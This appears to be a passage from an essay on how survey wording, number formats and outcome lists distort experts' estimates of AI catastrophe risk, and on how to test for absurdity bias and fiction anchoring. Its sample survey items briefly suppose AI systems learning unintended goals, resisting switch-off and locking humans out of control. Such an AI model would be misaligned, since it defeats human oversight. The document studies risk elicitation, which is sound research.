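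Anyone looking for bias should check whether the expert answered a different question before attributing a low risk estimate to absurdity bias or a high one to fiction anchoring.

### A test aimed at the two biases

None of these surveys was designed to detect absurdity bias or fiction anchoring. A test for them would describe the same event, such as an AI takeover by 2100, in four ways and give each expert one description at random.

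| Version | What the expert reads |
|---|---|
| Neutral | By the end of 2100, AI systems control most governments and armed forces, and people are unable to regain control. |
| Film | The neutral text, followed by: "Some people compare this to *The Terminator*." |
| Technical | By the end of 2100, automated systems direct most state and military functions, and no human institution can override them. |
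| Mechanism | The neutral text, followed by: "For example, companies might reward AI systems for results, some systems might learn goals nobody intended, and people might depend on them too much to switch them off." |

An expert with neither bias should give about the same probability for every version. If absurdity bias affects the estimates, the film's name should lower them, because it makes the event sound sillier, and the technical wording should raise them. Explaining the mechanism should raise them too, because a strange outcome seems less strange when people can see how it could happen. After giving a probability, the experts could also rate how strange the event sounded. Under absurdity bias, the versions that sound strangest should get the lowest estimates.

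If experts anchor on fiction, naming the film should change their answers, in a direction that depends on whether they remember the robots or the humans' resistance. The technical wording should have an effect only if the neutral wording already reminded experts of films, and it should then shift answers in the opposite direction from the film wording.

A lower estimate in the film version could therefore come from either bias. Adding a fifth group, who read the name of a film in which the machines win, would help tell the two biases apart. If both films lower the estimates equally, the likely cause is that any film makes the idea sound silly. If the estimates are higher in the new group than in the original film group, the experts are using the plot as a starting point.

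If the film's name makes sceptics more sceptical and worried experts more worried by the same amount, the average estimate will not change, and researchers could wrongly conclude that films have no effect. To avoid this, they should ask everyone for a general view of AI risk some weeks earlier and then analyse worried and sceptical experts separately. A worried expert whose estimate depends on dramatic wording should give a lower estimate in the technical version.

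All versions of the question must also describe the same event, and the version that names the film is the most likely to fail this requirement. An expert who reads "*The Terminator*" may think the question is about a war with robots and sensibly give a lower probability. Researchers should therefore ask every expert, after they answer, whether a bloodless takeover by software would count. If the film group answers "no" more often than the other groups, its lower estimates may reflect a narrower reading of the question.

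The mechanism version has a different problem, which is that it may teach people something. An expert who had never heard the argument would be right to change his estimate after reading it, so the comparison is cleanest among experts who already know the argument. The mechanism version also needs the words "for example", because without them it would describe only one route to a takeover and should get a lower probability than the neutral version.

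Such a test would need about 650 experts in each group to have roughly a four-in-five chance of detecting a shift of eight percentage points in the share who give at least 10%. Four groups of that size would total about 2,600 people, nearly as many as answered the 2023 survey. Even then, the test would often miss smaller shifts and shifts confined to a minority of experts.

None of the expert surveys described here included this comparison. The question about losing control of AI is closest to the mechanism version, and it raised the share of respondents giving a probability of at least 10% by four percentage points. Carpenter and Young's study of the label "killer robots" is closest to the film version, but they asked the public about a weapon, not experts about the probability of a catastrophe.

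## How percentages, odds and lists of outcomes change small probabilities

Changing how people write down a probability has moved estimates of extinction much further than rewording the question. In 2022, alongside its tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 college graduates for the chance of human extinction by 2100. They answered in percentages, and the median was 5% for extinction from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Both medians were between those of the tournament's superforecasters and experts.

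The institute then surveyed the same sample again, this time giving people ten examples of events with known probabilities and asking them to fill in the X in "a 1 in X chance". The examples included a fair coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning (about 1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (about 1 in 10 million). The median for human extinction fell to 1 in 15 million, and the median for extinction from AI fell to 1 in 30 million. The earlier estimate for human extinction was 5%, or 1 in 20, so it fell by a factor of 750,000.

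The median for AI was two-fifths of the median for all causes in the first survey and half of it in the second, so the ratio barely changed. People seem to have had a fairly stable idea of how the two risks compare but almost no idea what probability to give either one.

### The format or the examples

The institute changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so nobody can tell which change lowered the estimates. It also asked the same people twice. Someone who answers 5% and then sees a list of very rare events may take the list as a hint that 5% was too high.

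An experiment with four random groups, in which each person answers only once, would separate these causes.

| | No examples | Ten examples |
|---|---|---|
| Answer as a percentage | Group A | Group B |
| Answer as 1 in X | Group C | Group D |

Groups A and D repeat the institute's two surveys. If the format lowered the estimates, group C's should be about as low as D's, and B's about as high as A's. If the examples lowered them, B's should be low and C's high. If only D's are low, then lowering the estimates takes both the examples and a format that makes tiny numbers easy to write. Group B would have to see the examples as percentages, so the chance of dying from lightning would be written as 0.0003%.

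In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, a forum post that introduced the tournament, readers debated the likely result. One expected the format to matter because people see odds in lotteries and percentages in elections. Another suspected that the examples of rare events mattered, and proposed pairing percentages with rare events and odds with common ones, such as rolling a five (1 in 6) or dying in a car accident (1 in 100). That version would also show whether the rarity of the examples matters or only their presence.

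A little evidence suggests that the examples matter. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, described a follow-up survey in which the institute removed the rarest examples from the list. Several people then gave extinction from AI the lowest probability left on the list. Karger thought they might be bad at judging small probabilities, or might just be trying to say that the risk was very low.

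Examples of rare events can also raise an estimate. In the same interview, Rodriguez guessed that an American's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting was below one in a million. After Karger told her the figure for lightning, she reasoned that stings probably kill more people and raised her guess to 1 in 70,000, close to Karger's answer of 1 in 50,000. She could make this comparison because she knew something about allergies and thunderstorms. It is much harder to judge whether an AI takeover is more or less likely than a lightning strike.

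Odds can also mislead, because a bigger number means a smaller risk. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, put an American's annual risk of dying in a flood at 1 in 8 million and in an earthquake at 1 in 9 million. The flood risk is greater, but a hurried reader may think the opposite. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) warns against comparing risks in this format for that reason, and suggests giving the same figure in more than one format. A survey could show respondents their answer as "1 in 2,000, which is 0.05%" and let them correct it.

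### Whether experts are affected

A member of the institute's staff, commenting in a personal capacity, thought the format had probably affected the tournament's participants less than the public, because most of the experts had already formed considered views on these risks and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. The reply was that a smaller effect could still be large. If using odds lowered the experts' estimates by a factor of 10,000 and the superforecasters' by a factor of 1,000, both groups would be affected far less than the public, but the experts' 3% for extinction from AI would still fall to about 1 in 330,000 and the superforecasters' 0.38% to about 1 in 260,000.

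The tournament's data partly support the staff member's view. Superforecasters answered in percentages, but their highest estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 100 billion times their lowest non-zero estimate, so the format did not stop all of them from giving tiny numbers. The format may still have influenced the many who answered between 0.1% and 1%.

In September 2024, Karger said that the institute had not yet tried the second method on experts or superforecasters. His collaborator Pavel Atanasov was leading a broader experiment that used questions with known answers. The first few hundred participants had forecast rare events more accurately with some methods than with others, though Karger didn't know whether the result would hold up.

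Many AI experts have already published a probability estimate, which would complicate a test on them. An expert who has said "10%" on several podcasts will write "1 in 10" without thinking, and the matching answers will show only that the expert can convert percentages. Researchers could instead ask about a related event for which the expert has no prepared answer, such as an AI catastrophe that begins in a particular decade.

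Intelligent people can use percentages oddly. Karger recalled an interview in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said she had to be an optimist about extinction from AI. When asked whether she meant a zero chance, Khan said, in Karger's paraphrase, "Not zero. Maybe like 15%." A safety researcher who gave the same number would be considered fairly worried.

### Fifty per cent and other round numbers

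People often say "fifty-fifty" when they mean that they have no idea. In *Fifty–Fifty = 50%?* (1999), Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin found that people were more likely to answer "50%" when they had to write in a number than when they could mark a printed scale. The response format didn't change how likely the events were, so some of the extra 50s can't have been real estimates.

Answering 50% to mean "don't know" matters most for unlikely events. If a tenth of a group does this and everyone else says 1%, the mean is 5.9%. The median stays at 1%, which is a good reason to report medians, but even a median is misleading when enough people answer this way.

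AI researchers often answer 50% too. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), 269 AI researchers predicted what other researchers and the public think about whether AI will have experiences. The median prediction was exactly 50% for both groups, although the means were 44% for researchers and 53% for the public. The quartiles were also round numbers (20% and 60% for researchers, 30% and 75% for the public). Some respondents may have sincerely meant 50%, since other people's opinions are hard to guess.

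Offering ranges instead of a blank box doesn't stop people from choosing the middle to mean "no idea", and it makes those answers harder to spot. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, the median answer fell in the 40% to 60% range, which would have included both people who had no idea and people who thought the chances were about even. A follow-up question can separate the two groups. The US Health and Retirement Study, a long-running survey of older Americans, has asked some people who answered 50% whether they thought the two outcomes were equally likely or were just unsure.

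Charles Manski and Francesca Molinari used the same American study to work out how much people round, by looking at each person's answers to many questions. If someone only ever says 0%, 50% or 100%, their 50% could mean anything from 25% to 75%. A 50% from someone who also gives answers like 3% or 48% is probably more exact. This method would suit experts on AI risk, many of whom have made dozens of forecasts. If an expert never gives a number between 0% and 5%, for example, their 5% could mean 3%.

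### Spreading probability over a list

People who have to divide 100% among several options tend to start by giving each an equal share, and then adjust too little. Craig Fox and Robert Clemen demonstrated this in 2005 by showing different groups the same possibilities divided into different sets of options. People gave an outcome more probability when it was listed separately than when it was grouped with others. The effect was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but leading decision analysts, whose work includes asking people for probabilities, still showed it.

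The pull towards equal shares distorts small probabilities most, proportionally. Suppose each answer gives a tenth of the weight to an equal split between the options and the rest to what the person believes. With five options, the equal share is 20%. A sceptic who believes a catastrophe has a 1% chance will report 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 1%, or 2.9%, nearly three times what they believe. A worried expert who believes 60% will report 56%, only slightly less than they believe.

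AI Impacts used a question of this kind in its 2022 survey, which asked researchers to divide 100% among five possible long-run effects of human-level AI, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad", with human extinction as an example of the last. The median for "extremely bad" was 5%. An equal split would have given each outcome 20%, so researchers clearly did not just divide the probability equally, but some sceptics may have given 5% when they believed much less. AI Impacts could test this by merging the two good outcomes into one for a random half of its sample. An equal share would then be 25%, and if the figure for "extremely bad" also rose, the answers would depend partly on the list.

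Something similar happens when people mark answers on a line. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) describes medical specialists who estimated probabilities for patients with cancer of the oesophagus by marking several on one line, labelled only at 0, 0.5 and 1. Although the specialists knew the disease well, the labels gave them very little guidance, and they appeared to space their marks partly for looks.

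Leaving an outcome off a list lowers the probability people give it. In 1978 Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might not start. People who saw the full diagram gave "all other problems" about 8%. Another group saw the diagram without three of its branches, including ignition faults. Their figure for "all other problems" should have risen to about 47% to cover the missing faults, but it rose only to 14%. Experienced mechanics made the same mistake. If a survey designer leaves out AI takeover because it seems too silly to list, respondents who think it possible will therefore put too little under "other", and the results will seem to support the designer's view.

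### When the parts outweigh the whole

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler explained many of these results with support theory, published in 1994. According to the theory, people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves. Each description has some amount of support, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems, and the judged probability of A rather than B is:

P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

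Here s(A) is the support for A. Unpacking a description, which means splitting it into parts, usually raises its total support, because the parts remind people of overlooked possibilities or make possibilities easier to imagine.

Tversky and Koehler asked students how likely various causes were for a randomly chosen death in the United States. On average, the students put natural causes at 58% as a single category, but their estimates for heart disease (22%), cancer (18%) and other natural causes (33%) added up to 73%. The true figure was above 90%, so unpacking the category brought the total closer to the truth. The true figure for unnatural causes was below 10%, so unpacking moved that total further from the truth, from 32% to 53%. If an expert's total rises after unpacking, the expert's estimates are therefore inconsistent, but either total could be the more accurate one.

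Suppose an expert gives "AI causes a catastrophe" 5 units of support and "AI causes no catastrophe" 95. The expert's estimate is 5 / (5 + 95), or 5%. A researcher then splits the catastrophe into a takeover, a pandemic engineered with AI's help, a war begun by automated weapons, and anything else. If the expert gives these 4, 3, 3 and 2 units, the total is 12 and the estimate rises to 12 / (12 + 95), or about 11%.

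The researcher could also split the good outcome into cases where AI progress stalls, developers find reliable ways to control their systems, or governments stop the dangerous projects. Suppose this raises the support for "no catastrophe" from 95 to 140.

| | "No catastrophe" left whole | "No catastrophe" split |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe left whole | 5% | 3.4% |
| Catastrophe split | 11% | 7.9% |

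The expert has learned nothing about AI between these four answers, except perhaps some possibilities worth considering. Worried experts tend to list the ways things could go wrong, and sceptics the ways they could go right, so each side's usual way of explaining the subject makes its own conclusion seem more likely.

Listing the routes to an outcome doesn't always raise people's estimates of its probability. Uma Karmarkar and Daniella Kupor found in 2023 that people who saw several routes, each with a low probability beside it, could judge the outcome less likely. They called this the Unlikelihood Effect and thought that low numbers made people think of unlikeliness. Ingendahl tested another explanation, that some people combine the numbers wrongly. For example, someone who averages four routes of 3% each will answer 3%, but the total is 12% if no two routes can happen together. So an expert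 who lists ten routes to disaster may lower the audience's estimate by giving each a low probability, even if the same list without numbers would have raised it.

When an expert's probabilities for separate outcomes don't add up to the probability they gave for the whole group, a researcher can adjust the numbers until they do. *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy* (2018) calls this coherentization and describes it as a way to make judgements more accurate. One version keeps the sum of the squared changes as small as possible. If an expert gives 4%, 3% and 5% for three routes that can't happen together, but 4% for the chance that any of them happens, the three add up to eight points too much. Lowering each by two points and raising the overall figure by two gives 2%, 1% and 3%, which add up to the new overall figure of 6%. The method works badly for very small probabilities,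 because the same two-point cut would put a route at 0.01% below zero. It is usually better to show the expert the inconsistency and ask which number was wrong.

### Looking for the two biases

An expert who thinks a takeover has a 0.5% chance and one who thinks it absurd will both tick "less than 1%" if that is the lowest option. Yet the ratio between their estimates is larger than the ratio between 1% and 60%. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.3%. A scale that stopped at 1% would have hidden that figure.

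Even when forecasters type a number into a blank box, it can be unclear what they mean by it. Grilo (2024) found in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* that 7 of the tournament's 163 forecasters on the question gave extinction from AI a probability of exactly 0. Under Bayes' rule, no evidence can raise a probability of zero. Some of the seven may have meant that, but others were probably rounding.

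A researcher can look for absurdity bias by giving half the experts a scale that ends at "less than 1%" and the other half one that continues down to "less than 1 in a billion". An expert who estimates 0.5% will choose the matching option on the longer scale. If many experts in both groups choose the bottom option, they are probably saying that the idea isn't worth considering. They may have good reasons for that, so the researcher should ask which premise they reject.

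The longer scale brings back the problem of lists, because it adds about seven options below 1% and undecided people may pick one in the middle. A reader of Morris (2023), *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, suggested asking for the order of magnitude first, such as between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and then narrowing it down. The first step would still give experts a list. Starting half of them at the top and half at the bottom would show how much the order mattered. Whatever the scale, people also tend to treat a very unlikely event as impossible until someone asks about it and then give it too much weight, as Morris notes.

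To test for fiction anchoring, researchers should compare two lists of equal length that cover the same catastrophes. One would describe them vividly, with robot armies and a machine that locks its operators out. The other would use dull terms such as "loss of control over military systems". Any list may inflate the total, so a researcher who compared the vivid list with no list could mistake this unpacking effect for the influence of films. If the vivid list raises estimates more than the dull one, the imagery accounts for some of the increase. Both groups should also give a single figure for all AI catastrophes before they see their list, to show whether the worried experts or the sceptics changed their estimates more.

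## What a changed answer says about the underlying belief

Suppose an expert says that AI has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100. A month later, she answers a reworded version of the question with 0.01%. The new wording may have biased her, but at least five other explanations fit both answers, and researchers can tell them apart only by collecting more answers.

### Random noise

Sanborn, Zhu and colleagues (2025) report in *Noise in Cognition* that people give different probabilities for the same event on different occasions, even when they have learned nothing in between. People also reverse their choice between two gambles about a quarter of the time when they see the pair again, if the gambles are worth about the same on average.

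Researchers can check for noise by asking the expert again in identical words. If her answers still range from 5% to 0.01%, the rewording may have had no effect. Noise tends to average out across a group, so it can't easily explain why hundreds of experts give lower answers to one wording than to another.

It doesn't always average out, though. Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, proposed that people judge a probability by recalling cases and counting how many fit, but miscount some of them. If they miscount a share d of the cases, their average estimate for an event with probability p is:

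average estimate = (1 − 2d) × p + d

If d is 5%, someone whose recalled cases support a probability of 0.01% will say 5% on average. Nobody can recall an AI catastrophe, so the model applies to AI risk only if people count imagined futures the same way they count recalled cases.

Costello and Watts also suggested a way to estimate d for each person. An expert's probabilities for "a takeover" and "a catastrophe without a takeover" should add up to her probability for "a takeover or some other catastrophe". In their model, the sum exceeds that probability by d on average, because each estimate includes an added d, and the sum includes it twice. So when an expert's sum is too high, some of the excess may be noise.

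### An answer built on the spot

The expert may have had no figure in mind until someone asked. Most people have no opinion about what their neighbour's piano is worth, but they will name a price if pressed.

*The samplr package* (Castillo, Li and Sanborn, 2026) describes models in which people estimate a probability by bringing a few cases to mind, each similar to the one before. The estimate then depends on which case they think of first. An expert asked a question that mentions *The Terminator* would think of robot wars first, and she might stop before she thought of anything else.

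*Subjective Confidence in the Response to Personality Questions* found that people were more likely to repeat an answer about themselves if they had first given it quickly and confidently. An expert who hesitates over a probability and says she isn't sure of it is more likely to have made it up on the spot.

When an expert's answer changes between two questions, one way to test her underlying belief is to show her both answers and ask which is closer to what she thinks. If she has a settled credence, she should pick the same answer regardless of which question came first. If she made up both answers on the spot, she may be unable to choose, or may stick with whichever she gave first.

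### A different event

An expert who gives a 5% chance to the permanent disempowerment of humanity and 0.01% to the death of every human hasn't changed her mind, because these are different outcomes. AI Impacts concedes that it can't tell which one its respondents had in mind, and suspects that the word "extinction" makes people think of different causes than "disempowerment" does. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part in its survey and regretted it, told Scientific American that the questions didn't specify how the harm would happen or make clear what the AI could do (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*).

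The remedy is to give the same definition with both wordings. If the gap closes, the expert had been answering two different questions. AI Impacts also asks people to talk aloud while answering draft questions, which can reveal misreadings the writers had not anticipated.

### Information in the wording

Two logically equivalent descriptions can still give a listener different information, because speakers don't choose between them at random. For example, people are more likely to call a cup "half empty" if it was full a moment ago. Sher and McKenzie (2006) called this information leakage. A listener who uses this information is reasoning well, so some framing effects are rational.

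In *Framing effects and rationality*, Sher and McKenzie use Bayes' rule to show that if speakers use a phrase more often when some fact is true than when it is false, hearing the phrase should make listeners more confident of that fact. As an invented example, suppose half of all survey writers find AI takeover silly, and 40% of these mention *The Terminator* in their questions, compared with 10% of the writers who take the idea seriously. An expert who sees the film mentioned should think there is an 80% chance that the writer finds takeover silly, compared with 40% if the question doesn't mention it.

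A respondent should revise her own estimate only if the question's writer might know something about AI that she doesn't. Information leakage therefore justifies a changed answer better for members of the public than for experts.

Merely asking a question can also give respondents information. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, told Scientific American that asking researchers about extinction promotes the idea that AI poses such a threat. Respondents may reason that nobody would ask if the idea were ridiculous. Comparing answers to two wordings can't detect this effect, because both are about extinction.

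Researchers can remove most of the information conveyed by the choice of wording by telling experts that a computer chose it at random. Ghasemi, Harris and Newell (2025), in *From preference shifts to information leaks*, tried something similar in six experiments with 1,211 people, using descriptions such as "90% chance of winning" and "10% chance of losing". The framing effect sometimes shrank when the speaker had little freedom to choose the words. It shrank consistently when the speaker and listener were competitors, as expected if people had been treating the wording as advice. Distrust may also have made them check the numbers more carefully.

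### Social pressure

An expert whose answer changes may have believed the same thing throughout and reported it differently. Coxon alleged that senior people at AI companies soften their public statements to sound sensible. Pressure can also raise estimates. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, suggest that some safety researchers give high estimates partly to show loyalty to their community.

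A question's wording can add to the reputational pressure on experts, since giving a high risk estimate is more embarrassing when the question mentions a robot film. Researchers can test for this by promising anonymity to a random half of the experts. If the wording changes answers only among those who weren't promised anonymity, they were probably protecting their reputations. But people may also think less carefully when their answers are anonymous.

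Experts who don't trust the promise could use a coin. Each expert tosses one in private. If it lands heads, she says "yes"; if it lands tails, she answers truthfully whether her estimate is above 10%. Nobody else can tell whether a particular "yes" came from the coin or from the expert's estimate. But if 60% of the group say yes, about 50 of those percentage points come from heads. The other 10 come from the half who answered truthfully, so about 20% of the experts put the risk above 10%.

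### Comparing the shift with the noise

A simple model shows how large a shift has to be before noise becomes an unlikely explanation:

stated log-odds = credence + effect of wording + noise

The model measures credence in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds. In base 10, a probability of 1% is about −2 and 0.1% is about −3, so a tenfold fall in a small probability is about one unit. A fall from 0.1% to 0.01% is also about one unit, though it is only 0.09 percentage points.

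Two hypothetical experts both answer 1% to a neutral question and 0.1% when the question names a film. Researchers have also asked each expert the neutral question many times over several months.

| | Steady expert | Erratic expert |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral wording | 1% | 1% |
| Film wording | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Typical difference between answers to identical wording | Factor of 2 | Factor of 10 |
| Chance of a tenfold difference from noise alone | About 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 3 |

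The "typical difference" is one standard deviation. A factor of 2 is 0.3 units of log-odds, so a shift of one unit is more than three standard deviations for the steady expert. For the erratic expert it is only one standard deviation, so her lower answer is almost no evidence that the film's name affected her.

A group of erratic experts can still provide good evidence. If 100 of them answer both questions, the standard deviation of their average shift is a tenth of a single expert's, so noise alone would almost never make their answers fall tenfold on average.

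Some experts should get the neutral question both times, in case news changes their minds between surveys. If their answers fall from 1% to 0.5% while the film group's fall from 1% to 0.1%, the wording accounts for a factor of five in the film group's tenfold drop.

The table's figures are based on a bell curve for noise, but Sanborn and colleagues found that noise often doesn't follow one. In tasks such as judging short intervals of time, people made large jumps more often than a bell curve predicts, so 1 in 1,000 is probably too low. Errors made close together in time also resembled each other, so an expert retested after five minutes will look steadier than one retested after a month. The time between identical questions should therefore match the time between different ones.

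Even with perfect data, the model can't identify which answer is closer to the expert's credence. If the neutral wording has no effect, her credence is 1% and the film's name lowered her answer to 0.1%. But she would give the same two answers if her credence were 0.1% and the "neutral" wording had raised her answer to 1%.

### Recognising the two biases

Absurdity bias is the best explanation when an irrelevant oddity lowers an expert's probability estimate and the expert, after seeing both versions of the question, rejects the lower estimate. Researchers could test for this by printing the same question with or without a cartoon robot in the margin. The cartoon doesn't change the event being estimated, whereas a silly detail in the scenario would make the event more specific and therefore less likely.

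Suppose an expert answers 0.1% with the cartoon and 1% without it, and this difference is much bigger than the one between her answers when she sees the same page twice. Both pages gave the same definition, the survey was anonymous, and she knew that a computer had chosen the layout. If she then says that the cartoon shouldn't have mattered and that she stands by the 1%, bias is almost the only explanation left.

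The test for fiction anchoring is similar, except that a reminder of a film should move the expert's estimate towards the film's outcome. A worried expert might say 40% when asked plainly and 60% after a reminder of a film in which the machines win. If she rejects the 60% on reflection, the film probably influenced her. Half the experts should see the plain question first, because some people will reject whichever answer they gave first once they have thought longer.

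Researchers can't assume that people who answer two versions of a question differently will see the difference as a mistake. Frisch (1989), in *True and Pseudo Framing Effects*, gave 31 students both versions of nine problems, then showed them each pair and asked whether the two should be treated alike. In one problem, the students chose between ways of fighting a disease, described either by lives saved or by lives lost. The description changed the answers of 65% of them, but only 10% thought it should. In another, they estimated how often they would play tennis with a painful elbow. Most expected to play more if they had paid for a club membership, and most thought the difference was justified.

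Later experiments found even less regret. *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* (McKenzie, Sher and colleagues, 2025) describes one in which 45% of participants rated the same minced beef differently when it was labelled "85% lean" rather than "15% fat". When they saw both labels together, only 15% of all participants changed a rating. Those who had been inconsistent rated their inconsistency, on average, as slightly reasonable.

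An expert who stands by both answers may still be biased, but she may also have a good reason for the change. If so, she should be able to say what she learned about AI from the cartoon or film. If she can't, standing by both answers is only weak evidence that she is unbiased.

### One credence, a range or none

This does not settle what kind of belief the expert was reporting with the answers 5% and 0.01%. Philosophers and decision theorists have described such beliefs in different ways.

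On one view, the expert has a single precise credence, and surveys measure it badly. This view assumes that people's choices reveal how strongly they believe things, and that for any clearly described event, their choices would switch at an exact probability. Researchers could look for that point by asking whether she would rather halve the probability of an AI catastrophe or that of an equally harmful event whose probability is known. If she picks the AI catastrophe when the other event has a 1 in 1,000 chance, but picks the other event when its chance is 1 in 100, her credence lies between 0.1% and 1%, and her answers of 5% and 0.01% were both wrong.

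She could also give both numbers while holding a single precise credence, without any measurement error. Suppose she finds three accounts of the future equally plausible, and they put the risk at 0.001%, 0.01% and 15%. The mean is about 5% and the median is 0.01%. By the rules of probability her credence is the mean, but she might give the median if a question makes her think of the middle account. Narayanan and Kapoor note that the usual rules for scoring forecasts reward people for reporting the mean, though the median may be closer to what we would call their true belief.

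AI Impacts doubts that respondents who answered 5% meant a much smaller probability. Someone who meant 0.0001% and wanted a whole number would write 0% or 1%, and if 5% meant less than 1%, other people's answers of 10% and 50% would be hard to interpret. AI Impacts also found that researchers who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or slightly higher numbers. This is weaker evidence, since worried people have more reason to think about the subject.

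Others deny that there has to be an exact switching point. They hold that the evidence about AI catastrophe is too thin to favour 1% over 1.1%, and that a belief should be no more exact than the evidence for it. They conclude that her credence is imprecise, and that a range such as 0.005% to 8% represents it better than any single number. Both of her answers fall inside that range, so neither was a mistake, and the wording only influenced which part of the range she reported.

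McKenzie and colleagues make a parallel argument about preferences. Someone may value a hat at between $10 and $20 without having an exact price above which they wouldn't buy it. If their values don't settle a choice, they can choose differently under different descriptions of it without making an error.

The same reasoning suggests a test for an imprecise credence. Suppose the expert can't decide whether to halve the AI risk or a 1 in 1,000 risk of equal harm. If she has a precise credence and the two risks seem exactly equal to her, she should choose to halve the known risk once it is raised to 1 in 500. If her credence spans a wide range, she still won't be able to decide.

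It is hard to justify ending her range at 8% rather than 9%, and she could excuse almost any inconsistency by widening it. Answers that stay within a range can also be biased. If naming a film always draws answers from the bottom of experts' ranges, anyone who reads only the published median will be misled.

The most sceptical view is that the expert has no credence at all. It assumes that a credence is a stable pattern in what a person says, expects and does, and that her responses on this subject form no such pattern. On this view, she gave the figures 5% and 0.01% only because she was asked, and absurdity bias had no belief to distort. The published figure could still mislead people.

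The public's answers in the two extinction surveys suggest that this view goes too far. It implies that her choices between risks should change as easily as her percentages, but in the surveys the ratio between the risk from AI and the risk from all causes held steady while both figures fell sharply. Researchers may learn more from an expert like her if they ask whether AI is more dangerous than nuclear war instead of asking for a percentage.

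### Are the estimates too unreliable for policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not base policy on estimates of the risk of extinction from AI. Their first premise is that a state shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject, for instance by restricting the release of AI models. Forecasters therefore have to justify their numbers, and Narayanan and Kapoor think a justification can come only from past cases, a theory, or the forecaster's own judgement.

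Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no past event is similar enough to human extinction from AI to base an estimate on. They also argue that there is no theory like the physics of asteroids, which lets scientists extrapolate from thousands of small impacts to the rare large ones. Estimates therefore rest on judgement, and they differ enormously. In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates ran from 0.25% to 12%. The forecasters' written reasons included the idea that AI might accidentally wipe out humanity by cooling the planet to make computers run faster. Narayanan and Kapoor see nothing wrong with such speculation, but they don't think it makes a forecaster's hunch more credible than anyone else's.

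They also argue that a good track record can't show who is right about very small risks. They imagine a forecaster who always states the true probability, and a rival who does the same but never goes below 1%. If the two forecast different sets of events, it would take around a hundred million forecasts under a common scoring rule to show with 95% confidence that the rival is worse.

That figure overstates the difficulty. If both people forecast the same events, roughly a hundred thousand forecasts would be enough, or about a thousand if every event had a true probability below 1%. But success on a thousand rare events of other kinds wouldn't show that a forecaster can judge the risk from AI.

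Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that suit a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. They reject restrictions on AI development, which they think are likely to increase the risk.

Unreliable estimates can still be good enough for some decisions, however. Suppose a safety measure is worthwhile if the risk is above 0.001%, while a halt to AI development is worthwhile only above 1%. The expert who said 5% and then 0.01% should support the safety measure on either answer. The unreliability of her estimates matters only for the halt, which is worthwhile at 5% but not at 0.01%.

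One reader of the essay replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would increase it, and that a policy that suits a range of estimates should also work when the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on those who want to restrict freedom. That is a principle about when governments may act, and someone can accept it without thinking the risk is low.

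Refusing to give a number doesn't avoid guessing either. AI Impacts points out that a government deciding whether to rush or regulate a technology is already acting on a guess about how much good and harm it will do. Molly Hickman adds in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024) that a word like "negligible" is also an estimate, and that readers will interpret it differently. Narayanan and Kapoor counter that numbers don't solve this problem, because experts turn vague fears into precise-looking figures and policymakers turn the figures back into vague fears.

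Numbers make some mistakes easier to find, including one in an example of Hickman's. She imagines a sceptic who puts the risk from AI at one in a million, but would raise that to one in a thousand if an AI-enabled cyberattack shut down the American power grid for a day. The sceptic gives such an attack a 1% chance. By Carlsmith's arithmetic, a 1% chance of moving to one in a thousand means the sceptic's current estimate should be at least one in 100,000, ten times the stated figure. Nobody could have caught the inconsistency if the sceptic had only called the risk "negligible".

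## Checking a judgement against reference classes

Narayanan and Kapoor think no past event is similar enough to human extinction from AI to provide a probability for it. Even if they are right, past events can help check a probability an expert has already given. A reference class is a set of past cases that resemble the case in question, and the base rate is how often the outcome occurred among them. An expert whose estimate is far from the base rates of several sensible classes should be able to explain the difference.

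Forecasters call this taking the outside view. The inside view means working out how the particular case will unfold. *Inside outside view*, a short summary of the research, describes students who pictured how, where and when they would do their Christmas shopping. They expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, and students who hadn't pictured it expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished three days before, so picturing the details had made the forecast less accurate. An expert who imagines an AI takeover scene by scene may make the same mistake, and so may one who imagines engineers fixing every fault in time.

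### How the check works

The expert should choose several reference classes before calculating anything. Otherwise they may be tempted to keep the classes that support the original estimate and forget the others. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, made a similar point about data in a 2005 email discussion. He wrote in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts* that leaving out cases because you can guess which way they would move the result may bias it. One safeguard is to have a worried expert and a sceptic propose two classes each, and keep all four.

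The next step is to find each base rate and match it to the outcome and period of the estimate being checked. An annual rate has to be converted to a rate per century before it can be compared with an estimate for 2100. An extinction rate can't be used to check an estimate of the chance that people lose control of AI but survive.

The expert then compares the base rates with the estimate and writes down a reason for any large gap. A good reason is a difference between AI and the members of the class that would make the outcome more or less likely. For example, a hostile AI might search for survivors and a volcano doesn't, which is a reason to go above the rate for natural disasters. Engineers can test an AI system before releasing it, which is a reason to go below the rate for animals that met human hunters.

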